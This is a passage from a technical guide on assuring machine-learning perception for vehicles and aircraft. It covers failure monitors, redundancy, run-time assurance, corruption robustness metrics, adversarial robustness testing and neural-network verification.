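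The monitor did better on images that the researchers had blurred or otherwise degraded. It rejected every error with medium defocus blur, but only because it rejected every image. With medium frosted-glass blur, the detector was wrong on 38.6 per cent of images, and the monitor rejected fewer than a sixth of these errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

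Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tried to predict when the object detector YOLOv8 would miss at least one person in a photograph. They used 2,693 test images from COCO, a large public dataset. They measured AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a worse score to a random image in which YOLOv8 missed someone than to a random image in which it missed no one, so 50 per cent is chance. Three out-of-distribution methods, which flag images unlike the training data, scored between 52.5 and 54.3 per cent. These low scores make sense because a detector can easily miss a half-hidden person in an ordinary photograph.

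Their own monitor, which compares the detector's internal values with those of a second, general-purpose vision network, scored 92.9 per cent. The comparison is uneven because they trained it on examples of the detector's successes and failures, while the other three methods had no examples of failures. With a threshold meant to reject 5 per cent of good images, recall among accepted images rose from 64.3 to 84.5 per cent.

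On drawings, paintings, bad-weather photographs and other unfamiliar images, the AUROC fell to 80.3 per cent, and recall rose only from 29.1 to 34.2 per cent. The paper's conclusion gives a recall of about 85 per cent for both familiar and novel images, which is inconsistent with its own results. In bad weather, the case closest to driving, recall rose from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. A monitor trained on failures can therefore be very useful in familiar conditions, but developers should rely on it less when conditions change.

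Results for lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, are weaker. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, monitored a lidar-based detector on 6,019 moments from 150 recorded drives. In 918 of them, the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor extending 50 metres ahead. Their best monitor, which tracks the detector's internal values over a second and a half, reached an AUROC of 0.704. When set to flag 95 per cent of the moments with a miss, it also flagged 76 per cent of the others. Only about 18 per cent of its alarms would then be correct, compared with 15 per cent if alarms were raised at random.

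The detector's own confidence was worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues suspect that misses are more common in crowded scenes, which also tend to contain an object the detector recognises with high confidence. A system that falls back only when confidence is low would therefore intervene at the wrong moments. They present their monitor as a lightweight supervisory signal, not a standalone safety mechanism.

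### Redundancy and common causes

A second channel can detect a pedestrian that the first one missed. Suppose each channel misses 1 pedestrian in 100, and the car brakes if either channel detects one. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same pedestrian in 1 in 10,000 cases (0.01 × 0.01).

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's misses have a common cause, such as heavy rain, that makes both channels miss together. The probability of a joint miss from the common cause is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The probability that the remaining misses coincide is 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, or roughly 1 in 900, which is about 11 times the rate for independent channels.

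A third channel with the same weakness hardly helps, because the common cause still makes all three fail in 1 case in 1,000. Reducing the share of failures that have a common cause from a tenth to a hundredth lowers the two-channel failure rate to about 1 in 5,000. Money is therefore better spent making two channels different than adding a third similar one.

*GURU* cites experience with digital control systems in nuclear plants, where the main concern is software faults present in every identical copy and the established defence is design diversity. Aircraft often carry three or four copies of a device and use voting to identify a failed one. This works for hardware that breaks at random, but identical copies of a network that receive the same image make the same mistake, so voting doesn't reveal it. Two different networks that use one camera are still both affected by its blind spots, and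 if they were trained on the same data, by the gaps and wrong labels in that data. A camera and a radar share fewer weaknesses, although both miss a child hidden behind a parked van.

The team can estimate the common share by counting how often both channels miss the same pedestrian. In 10,000 independent encounters, this would happen about 11 times if the common share were a tenth, and about once if the channels failed independently. Counting joint misses is therefore more informative than testing each channel separately.

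Braking whenever either channel reports a pedestrian roughly doubles false detections if both channels produce them equally often. Requiring both channels to agree removes most false detections but nearly doubles the misses. With a two-out-of-three vote, independent misses fall to about 3 in 10,000 and independent false detections also become rarer. If the channels fail for different reasons, the third is worth its cost when the function needs protection from both kinds of error.

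### A taxiing aircraft that can stop itself

Run-time assurance combines an unproven main function with a monitor and a trusted fallback. Its classic form is the Simplex architecture, in which a decision module switches to the fallback when the system nears the edge of its safe states. The standards body ASTM (2021) gives a machine-learning autopilot as an example in its run-time assurance standard for unmanned aircraft.

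Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a design from the aerospace company Collins. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a runway or taxiway, and this estimate guides the steering. Three monitors estimate the same distance by conventional means:

- The first integrates the velocity measured by GPS.
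- The second finds the painted line with edge and pattern detection.
- The third integrates acceleration from inertial sensors and takes over if the other two are unavailable.

A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then predicts where the aircraft would come to a stop and commands it to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. It also avoids needless stops, which matters because an aircraft standing on a runway is itself a hazard. Another monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, but the system uses it only to decide when to resume after an intervention. The engineers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof of correctness.

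To provoke errors, the researchers trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe, and did so again with a network trained on afternoon images and run at noon. According to Assured Autonomy, the project's website, the demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform and had support from DARPA, the US defence research agency. These runs show that the design can work, but do not give its probability of failure.

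The monitors are also less independent than they appear. The vision monitor and the network both use camera images, so fog can affect them both. The system uses the vision estimate to reset the GPS position, and the inertial monitor starts from one of the other two estimates. An error in one estimate can therefore spread to another, and a fault tree for this aircraft should include that path.

### Whether the monitor is easier to assure

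Cofer raises the objection that it may be impossible to define monitors and a fallback that are simpler to verify than the learned component. If so, the design only moves the verification problem to the monitors and fallback.

*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), written for NASA, sets requirements for a monitor. It must be simpler to specify and validate than the function it observes, and the conditions that make that function fail must not also disable the monitor. The team must assure the monitor to a level that matches the worst outcome it is meant to prevent, and analyse the new hazards it introduces, such as needless stops. Brat and Pai add that the team must still assure the main function.

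These conditions are realistic when checking an output is easier than producing it. Steering by camera is hard, but comparing a position with the edge of a taxiway takes a few lines of code. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) extends this idea to the fallback, where even a neural network can generate escape routes if a monitor verifies each one before use. This works because the vehicle can keep following the last verified route if the network finds no new one.

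The objection still applies to perception, because checking that no pedestrian is ahead is about as hard as detecting one. Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor relies on a second vision network with 86 million parameters, which is not simpler to validate in the sense Brat and Pai intend. A team can still use the monitor, but should claim only the benefit measured in tests of the whole system under each condition. The main protection against a missed pedestrian should come from a physically different sensor and a speed that leaves time to stop.

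## Measuring robustness to natural changes in the input

How fast a vehicle can go and still stop in time depends on how far away its detector can find a pedestrian, and that distance may be much shorter in fog than in sunshine. Robustness tests measure how much the detector's performance drops when the weather, lighting, camera or location changes.

### Choosing what to vary

The hazard analysis should determine which changes to test. A developer who picks them from a software library tests only what the library contains. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) starts from CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 ways in which computer vision can go wrong. Each entry combines a place in the vision process, such as the light source or the camera, with one of its properties and a way that property can change. For example, less transparent air between the camera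 and a pedestrian means fog, and a badly focused camera means blur. The paper keeps the 954 entries that a change to a single image could represent. It drops entries involving time, so a team whose detector works on video has to add cases such as a wiper crossing the lens.

Software can add rain, fog, glare, blur and sensor noise to existing photographs, but it cannot turn them into photographs of a new place. To see how the detector performs in new places, the team can leave one town out of the training data, test the detector there, and repeat this for several towns. The differences in results between towns give a rough idea of what to expect in the next one.

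The list of changes should not test the same weakness several times. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) treats two changes as overlapping when networks that are robust to one also tend to be robust to the other. If three of the 15 changes in a list are kinds of noise, noise could get a fifth of the weight in the average without anyone having decided that it matters that much.

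### From severities to a result

The test then follows five steps:

1. For each change, the team sets several severities, up to the limit of the operational design domain and one step beyond it.
2. It applies them to labelled test images that it has kept out of training.
3. It measures the miss rate and the false detections at each severity and compares them with the results on the unaltered images.
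4. It reports every result, the average weighted by how often each condition occurs, and the worst condition.
5. It repeats the test of the worst condition on new images, including real recordings.

The severity of a simulated change needs to be expressed in physical units. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) simulates fog as a random cloudy texture at five severity levels. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. By the usual formula, an object at distance d keeps a share e^(−3d/V) of its contrast, where V is the visibility. At 100 metres' visibility, a pedestrian 20 metres away keeps 55 per cent and one 40 metres away keeps 30 per cent. A fog texture that ignores distance corresponds to no particular visibility, so a good score at "level 3" cannot support a claim about the domain's 100-metre visibility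 limit.

*SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest of the five severity levels because it often obscures the object completely. This is reasonable when comparing models, since no model can find an object that isn't visible in the image. But if the domain includes such conditions, the car will still encounter them, so the team has to narrow the domain or add a sensor. An assessor should ask how the team handled any severity level missing from the results.

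A robustness report should include the result for the worst condition, because an average can hide it. *Later Is Better* (2026) reports an image classifier that was right on 66.4 per cent of images with brownish noise but only 18.7 per cent of images with a pattern called inverse sparkles. Its average over six such changes was about 47 per cent. The worst result can also make a system look weaker than it is. If a detector's true miss rate for pedestrians is 10 per cent in each of 20 conditions, and the team tests 200 independent pedestrians per condition, the worst condition will typically show a miss rate of about 14 per cent by chance alone. The team can repeat that test on new images to check whether the weakness is real.

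Some types of change should be left out of training and reserved for testing. According to *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026), earlier research found that training on particular corruptions does not carry over to unseen ones. As with rendered images, a detector trained on software-generated rain may learn only that version of rain. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) uses all eight of its robustness datasets only for testing, including COCO-C, a corrupted version of the COCO object-detection photographs.

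### Mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich made corruption tests comparable between laboratories. Their dataset, ImageNet-C, applies 15 changes at five severities to the test photographs of ImageNet, a large collection for image classification. For each change c, they add up a model's error rates E over the severities s and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c), summed from s = 1 to s = 5.

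The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, as a percentage. ResNet-50, a common network at the time, had an mCE of 76.7, which means that it made roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images, not that it got 76.7 per cent of them wrong. On clean images it made only 55 per cent as many errors, so its relative advantage over AlexNet was smaller on corrupted images.

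A variant, relative mCE, subtracts each model's error on clean images to measure only the error added by corruption. By this measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found hardly any progress from AlexNet to ResNet. Relative mCE is useful for research but can lead a safety engineer to choose the wrong model. Suppose detector A misses 5 per cent of pedestrians in clear weather and 20 per cent in fog, while detector B misses 24 and 25 per cent. B's miss rate rises less in fog, but A is safer in both conditions.

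Models have improved a great deal since then. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a score of 19.6 on ImageNet-C, presumably an mCE, for an image model with seven billion parameters, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor, DINOv2. Accuracy on clean images did not predict these scores well. SigLIP 2, another recent model, was slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images (89.1 against 88.4 per cent) but scored 30.0 on corrupted ones. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a similar finding that robustness and accuracy were only weakly correlated in models that combine images and text. Small differences between published scores mean little because researchers have prepared the test images in slightly different ways, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes.

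The evidence is less clear for driving. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) calls the robustness of modern detectors in bad weather "insufficiently characterised". *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) reports that detectors from the widely used YOLO family perform worse in real rain and snow. It explains that researchers often test on artificial weather because labelling real recordings by hand takes too much work. To avoid this work, it uses a large general-purpose model to label the training images. Such labels would be risky in a test set because the labelling model may miss the same pedestrians as the detector.

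### Limits based on what people can see

Hu and colleagues propose that if a change to an image does not affect a person's judgement, it should not affect the detector's. They measure visual change with an existing image-quality score, visual information fidelity (VIF), which is 1 for an undamaged image. They define visual change as 1 − VIF, or 0 if the alteration is invisible or improves the image.

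Hu and colleagues showed about 2,000 people photographs for a fifth of a second each and asked whether they contained a car. They sorted the altered photographs by visual change and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse, which was 0.84 for frost and 0.48 for random colour shifts. Up to that limit, the model must be right as often on altered images as on the originals. It must also rarely change its answer when an image is altered, up to a separate limit (0.91 for frost), and this second requirement can be checked without labels.

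None of the 13 models tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. This is less serious than it sounds, because even a model with no true loss of accuracy would pass only one time in 20, regardless of the number of images. To pass, a model's measured loss plus 1.645 standard errors must be zero or less. ResNet-50 failed because it lost 0.45 percentage points of accuracy under noise, with a standard error of 0.61 points. On the ImageNet photographs, every measured loss was below one percentage point. Weaknesses were more serious on the small, blurry images of a second dataset, CIFAR-10, where one model's accuracy fell from 99.4 to 91.3 per cent when the contrast changed. A developer who adopts the method should derive a small allowable loss from the safety objective and test against that.

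Human vision is a sensible minimum, but it cannot serve as the safety target, because people also run over pedestrians they fail to see in the dark. The limits apply only to the task and the kind of images in the experiment, so a team building a pedestrian detector would have to repeat the experiment with images of pedestrians.

### Changes that should not matter

A metamorphic test checks how the output changes when the input changes in a known way. Repainting a parked car in an image should not move the box a detector draws around a pedestrian, and mirroring the image should mirror the box. Because the test needs only a rule relating the two outputs, testers can run it on millions of unlabelled recordings. The result is the share of image pairs that break the rule.

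Hendrycks and Dietterich apply the same idea to short sequences in which an image slowly tilts, brightens or slides sideways. Their flip probability is the share of neighbouring frame pairs for which the model's prediction changes.

These tests find problems that don't show up in miss rates. Suppose a detector misses 100 of 1,000 pedestrians in dry weather and 100 of the same 1,000 when software adds light rain. The miss rate is 10% both times. If the detector misses the same people both times, the rain hasn't changed any results. If the misses are unrelated, only about 10 people are missed both times, and the rain has changed the result for about 180.

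Stability alone proves little, though, because a detector that never finds anyone passes every stability test. Consistent errors can even be worse than scattered ones, because the sign detector's rule of 6 detections out of 12 can tolerate scattered errors. The tester must also be sure that the change is irrelevant, since fog that completely hides a pedestrian should change the output.

### Recall in each situation

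*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) sorts existing results by the conditions in which they occurred, whereas robustness tests on altered images compare conditions that the team has created. Herd and Kelly work at Fraunhofer IKS, and the study is part of the Safe AI Engineering project.

They trained a large YOLOv12 detector on BDD100K, a set of 100,000 labelled driving images, and tested it on the 10,000 validation images. They counted each labelled person as one trial, which the detector either passed or failed, and grouped the trials by weather and time of day:

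| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The last two columns come from subjective logic, a method that divides a judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. For r people found and s missed, the formulas are

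belief = r / (r + s + W), uncertainty = W / (r + s + W), expected recall = belief + a · uncertainty.

W sets how much evidence it takes to reduce the uncertainty, and a is the recall assumed without any evidence. Herd and colleagues use W = 2 and a = 0.5, which amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. In fog at dawn or dusk, the belief is 5/24, or 0.208, and the uncertainty is 2/24, or 0.083. The expected recall is 0.208 + 0.5 × 0.083 = 0.25, compared with a raw recall of 5/22, or 0.227.

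This matters most when there is very little evidence. The test images contained one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The formula gives an expected recall of 0.33, almost all of which comes from the assumed value. With a = 0.1, the result would be 0.07. A cautious team would choose a low value of a, or report that it has only one observation.

The uncertainty depends only on the number of people, so it would be 0.083 whether the detector had found all 22 or none. An interval for the recall is more informative. Under the same assumptions, the recall lies between about 0.10 and 0.44 with 95 per cent probability. Even the upper end is far below the recall of 0.65 on a clear day.

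Herd and colleagues distinguish situations with low recall and little uncertainty, which need a better model, from situations where recall seems adequate but uncertainty is high, which need more tests. They oddly put fog at dawn or dusk in the second group, although their table lists its expected recall as 0.25. More tests would make the figure more precise, but a developer already has reason to exclude this situation from the domain or improve the detector.

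The interval is probably too narrow, because people in the same image, like successive images of one sign, are not independent trials. If the 22 people came from only a handful of images, one very bad image could account for many of the 17 misses. The team should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole images or drives instead of individual people. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that misses may cluster in conditions their categories do not separate, such as dark clothing at night, and that missing a nearby pedestrian is worse than missing a distant one.

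They also combine the situations into one overall figure, weighted by how often each occurs. Because the weights come from the same images, the expected recall is again 0.653. The uncertainty is 21 times the pooled value but still only 0.0017, so an assessor who saw only this figure would not learn that recall is lower in fog at dawn or dusk. Even if those conditions made up 5 per cent of encounters and recall were 0.65 in all the others, the overall recall would fall only to 0.63.

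### When the situation is uncertain or mislabelled

A car in service often cannot identify its situation with certainty, so CUBICS divides each result among the possible situations according to their probabilities. If the weather is clear with a probability of 0.8 and foggy with a probability of 0.2, one missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 misses in clear weather and 0.2 in fog.

The rule is simple, but it ignores what the miss itself reveals about the weather. Suppose the detector misses 35 per cent of people in clear weather and 75 per cent in fog. By Bayes' rule, the probability of fog after a miss is

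0.2 × 0.75 / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.35) = 0.35.

CUBICS assigns only 0.2 of the miss to fog. It also gives fog too large a share of the successes, so the detector seems better in fog than it is. The two main experiments, the BDD100K study and a simulation, do not test the sharing rule, because the situation was known in both. The simulation ran 5,000 trials in eight situations, and CUBICS recovered the failure rates that Herd and colleagues had set.

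To test the effect of wrong labels, the researchers moved up to half of the clear-day results into one of two other situations. The estimate for snowy nights, which had plenty of evidence, changed moderately. The estimate for fog at dawn changed visibly after even a few wrong labels. One per cent of the clear-day results is about 42 people, of whom the detector found 28. According to the formulas, adding them to the 22 people in fog raises the expected recall from 0.25 to 0.51.

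Herd and colleagues' formula for uncertainty is 2 / (r + s + 2), so any added evidence reduces it, whether the label is right or wrong. Yet they write that uncertainty increases as wrongly labelled evidence accumulates, and conclude that mislabelling mostly makes the situations look alike without creating false confidence. In the example, uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.03, and the developer becomes more confident in a worse estimate. Rare situations contain few images, so the team can check all of their weather labels by hand.

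### Whether robustness belongs in the error budget

Researchers usually report robustness separately from accuracy on ordinary test data. Pai disagrees with this from a safety standpoint. If a model fails when there is rain on the lens, he argues, the developers did not describe the operational design domain and the distribution of inputs properly. Aviation already treats a lack of robustness in conventional software as a fault in the requirements. Reserving a share of the error budget for such failures, as he proposes, divides the generalisation error into two parts:

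R = R_robustness + R_other.

The sum must stay within the limit derived from the safety objective, which was 0.124 per image for the sign detector. Suppose 5 per cent of images have raindrops on the lens, and the network misses the sign in half of them. These misses add 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 to the sum. The remaining 0.099 allows a miss rate of about 0.104 in the other 95 per cent of images. If the network's target for those images is still 0.1, the tolerance shrinks from 0.024 to about 0.004. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so the test needs over 30 times as many images, and keeping the lens dry would probably cost less.

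Unlike mCE, this calculation weights each change by its real-world frequency. Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness does the same, but their benchmark gives every change equal weight, so a model could improve its mCE by handling a kind of blur better even if an aircraft's camera never produces it.

The weakness of Pai's proposal is that good performance in common conditions can offset failure in a rare one. As with the faded signs, the limit on missed signs is much stricter than the per-image limit. Even if the component makes no other errors, a disturbance that hides a sign in all 12 images must not affect more than one approach in 5,000. Robustness failures should therefore count towards the limit on missed signs, and each foreseeable condition should have its own maximum miss rate.

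Each condition still has to be measured separately, because the budget is the sum of each condition's miss rate multiplied by its frequency. If the aircraft moves to an airport with twice as much fog, a team that has measured fog separately can recalculate the total. With only a combined error rate, it would have to repeat the test. Deliberate attacks do not fit into this sum because an attacker chooses when they happen, so they have no natural frequency.

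## Measuring robustness to worst-case changes

Deliberate attacks do not occur at a natural rate, so the developer has to check whether any change within a stated limit makes the component fail. This matters even without an attacker, because a detector that misses a pedestrian when some pixels get slightly brighter may also miss her when there is ordinary sensor noise.

There are three kinds of evidence:

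- A search looks for a harmful change. If it finds one, the component is not robust within the limit. If it finds none, the search may have been too weak.
- A probabilistic certificate rules out every harmful change within the limit, with a small, known chance of being wrong.
- A proof rules them out for certain, provided that the software behind it is correct and analysed the same network that goes into service.

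### The perturbation ball

The limit usually takes the form of a perturbation ball, the set of all inputs within a distance ε of a given input. If δᵢ is the change in pixel value i, the two most common ways to measure the distance are

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| and ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²).

With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 lets every value change by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. An ℓ₂ ball limits the combined size of all the changes. CIFAR-10 images have 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values each. An ℓ₂ radius of 0.5 allows one value to change by half the full range, or all 3,072 to change by about 2.3 levels each. A robustness figure therefore cannot be interpreted without the norm and the radius.

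### Searching for a failure

Adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which a search of the ball finds no altered version that the model misclassifies. For a detector, the equivalent is the recall that remains after the search. A typical search calculates how each pixel value affects the model's error, moves all the values a small step in the direction that increases the error, and pulls the image back into the ball if the step took it outside. It repeats this many times, often from several starting points.

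The true share of robust images can be lower than the adversarial accuracy but never higher. The search overstates robustness if it takes too few steps or if the model's design interferes with it. For example, if a network rounds its internal values, a tiny change to a pixel may have no effect on the output, so the search gets no information about which way to change the pixel. The harmful images still exist, and a search adapted to the design may find them.

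RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reduces this problem by running the same four searches, together called AutoAttack, on every model. In its 2020 table, an ordinary network classified 94.78 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but its adversarial accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 was zero. Three published defences had an adversarial accuracy of 0.28 per cent or less.

By April 2026 the leading model, from 2024, had an ordinary accuracy of 93.68 per cent and an adversarial accuracy of 73.71 per cent. The runner-up scored 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a search adapted to its design reduced this to 73.10 per cent. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, RobustBench's leading model had an ordinary accuracy of 75.22 per cent and an adversarial accuracy of 42.66 per cent.

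Testing shortcuts can also raise the score. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses only three searches and a quarter of the test images to save computing time, and estimates that its figures are about half a percentage point higher than the leaderboard's. An assessor can rely on a bad result because anyone can confirm it by running the model on the altered images. If the result is good, the assessor should ask how many steps and starting points the search used, and whether anyone tried to adapt the search to this model.

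### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing produces a probabilistic certificate for almost any classifier. The developer makes many copies of an image and adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The developer then runs the network on each copy and takes the most common class as the answer.

Let p be a lower bound on the probability that the network gives the top class to a noisy copy. If someone alters the original image by an ℓ₂ distance r, this probability cannot fall below

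Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The top class keeps its majority as long as this value is above one half, which is the case for every r below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 0.58, so no change with an ℓ₂ length below 0.58 can alter the answer.

The certificate is probabilistic because the developer has to estimate p from a sample. Suppose the developer picks the likely top class from a few copies, then makes n new ones, and the network puts all of them in that class. The bound of 0.99 holds with 99.9 per cent confidence if 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.001, which takes 688 copies. Certifying ten camera images a second would then take nearly 7,000 runs of the network every second. More copies raise R only slowly, and even 100,000 unanimous results would bring it to no more than about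 0.95.

The certificate covers the majority vote over noisy copies, so it doesn't apply if the team installs the network without the noise. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers p. The same radius also covers less change per value in a larger image when the change is spread evenly. A change of 0.58 is then about 2.7 brightness levels per value in a CIFAR-10 image, but about an eighth of a level in a colour image of 640 × 640 pixels.

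### Interval bounds and branching

Formal verification of a network means proving mathematically that its output has a required property for every input in a given set. Suppose a network with two inputs calculates

y = 0.3 + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves all others unchanged. A positive y means that a sign is present. The developer wants to prove that y stays positive for all x₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and all x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1.

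In this ball, x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ both lie between 0.8 and 1.2, so ReLU changes neither. The formula simplifies to y = 0.3 − 2x₂, so y lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and the property holds.

The simplest verifiers use interval bounds. They pass only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity to the next layer, without simplifying formulas. Here the lower bound on y is 0.3 + 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.1, and the upper bound is 0.3 + 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.7. This range contains every value y can take but is too wide to prove that y is positive. An output of −0.1 would require x₁ to be 0.9 in one term and 1.1 in the other.

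Branching divides the ball into pieces and calculates bounds for each. If x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.0, both ReLU terms lie between 0.8 and 1.1, and the lower bound on y rises to 0. The other half also gives a lower bound of 0, but the proof needs a positive one. Halving both pieces again gives a lower bound of 0.05 in all four, which completes the proof. The choice of cut matters, because if the verifier halves the range of x₂ instead, the lower bound for x₂ between 0 and 0.1 is still −0.1.

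Cutting the range of every value in a CIFAR-10 image in half would create 2³⁰⁷² pieces, so verifiers for images need a better method. Linear bound propagation passes on formulas as well as ranges, so the two x₁ terms in the example cancel and it finds the exact range without any cuts. It is inexact only where a ReLU's input v could be either negative or positive. For v between −1 and 1, the best straight line above the ReLU is (v + 1)/2, which is 0.5 too high at v = 0. The verifier can remove this error by treating negative and positive v as separate cases, but k such ReLUs may require 2ᵏ cases, which is why verifiers often run out of time.

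### The ACAS Xu networks

The classic test of formal verification is ACAS Xu, a drone collision-avoidance system whose neural networks approximate large tables. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe its 45 networks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five inputs describing the positions and motion of the two aircraft and outputs a score for each of five turn advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

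Researchers wrote ten properties for these networks in 2017. Under one of them, a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 checks. In the original work, checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools completed all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved that the property holds in 139 cases and found a violation in the other 47.

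A quarter of the checks thus produced a specific input for which the network breaks its requirement. Engineers can examine whether such a situation could occur in flight, and then retrain the network or use the original table in that region. The 139 proofs cover only single advisories, so a sequence of individually acceptable advisories could still end in a collision.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

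Eight teams took part in the 2025 competition, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The main track had 16 sets of tasks that year and 24 in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branching. It solved 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, or 94 per cent. A task also counts as solved when the tool finds a failure, which happened 1,182 times, so 94 per cent is not the share of robust cases. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six of the sets.

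| Task | Network parameters | Proved | Failure found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet images | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 images, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ImageNet images, VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Road signs, binary networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

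The number of parameters does not reliably indicate difficulty. The tool solved every task for a network with 138 million parameters, although some of those tasks allowed only one pixel to change, but it failed to solve over a third of the tasks for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The shares of tasks solved are also a poor guide to results on typical images, since the organisers of several sets had removed the easy ones. Branching made a large difference. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses linear bounds without branching, solved 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu tasks and proved none of the CIFAR-100 properties.

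The task closest to pedestrian detection used a smaller version of the YOLO detector on images of 52 × 52 pixels. The tool had to prove that at least one box would still identify the same object with enough confidence, and α,β-CROWN did so in 66 of 72 cases. This result is encouraging, but a driving camera produces images with hundreds of times as many pixels.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which a tool has proved that no change within the ball alters the classification. The true share of robust images lies between the certified and the adversarial accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 66.0 per cent for a CIFAR-10 model at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The verifier timed out after 1,000 seconds on another 6.6 per cent of images, so the true share lies between 66.0 and 72.6 per cent. A wider version of the model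 had a certified accuracy of only 60.3 per cent, but the verifier timed out on 14.3 per cent of images, so the true share lies between 60.3 and 74.6 per cent. The wider model may be more robust, and its certified accuracy may be lower only because it is harder to verify.

Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks, 77 more than the winner. Some of these proofs may be wrong, because ACT had ten incorrect results on other sets and the transformer tasks contain few known failures that would expose a false proof. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no incorrect results, although its developers built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

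A reported failure is easy to check by running the network on the input, but a reported proof is harder to check. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that other software can check. Until then, a team that uses a proof as safety evidence should confirm it with a second, independently written tool. The team should also verify the inference model, not just the trained one.

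### Norm-bounded changes and real weather

The first part of ISO/IEC 24029, the international standard on this subject, is a 2021 technical report that sorts methods of assessing robustness into statistical, formal and empirical ones. The second part, from 2023, gives a procedure for formal methods. The developer has to state a property, such as stable output, and the set of inputs for which it must hold, then choose a suitable method and document the result. The standard does not set a radius or a pass mark. The developer chooses the set of inputs, and may choose a norm ball because it is convenient.

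*Science of Safe AI* objects that researchers often study norm-bounded changes to images, whereas practical disturbances come from rain, fog or people altering the scene. It adds that formal verification often cannot handle robustness to such disturbances because there is no formula for it. A calculation for fog supports the first objection. If a pedestrian 40 metres away differs from the background by 100 brightness levels in clear air, fog with 100 metres' visibility reduces the difference to about 30, so either her pixels or those behind her must change by at least 35 levels. A bound of 8 levels per pixel therefore excludes the foggy image.

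One reply is to verify physical changes directly. The developer adds a calculation that turns a physical quantity into the network's input image, and the verifier varies that quantity instead of the pixels. Suppose a change in lighting adds the same amount b to both inputs of the small network above, so that x₁ = 1 + b and x₂ = b. The formula becomes y = 0.3 + ReLU(1) − ReLU(1 + 2b). For b between −0.1 and 0.1, interval bounds now give the exact range of y, 0.1 to 0.5, without branching, because only one quantity varies.

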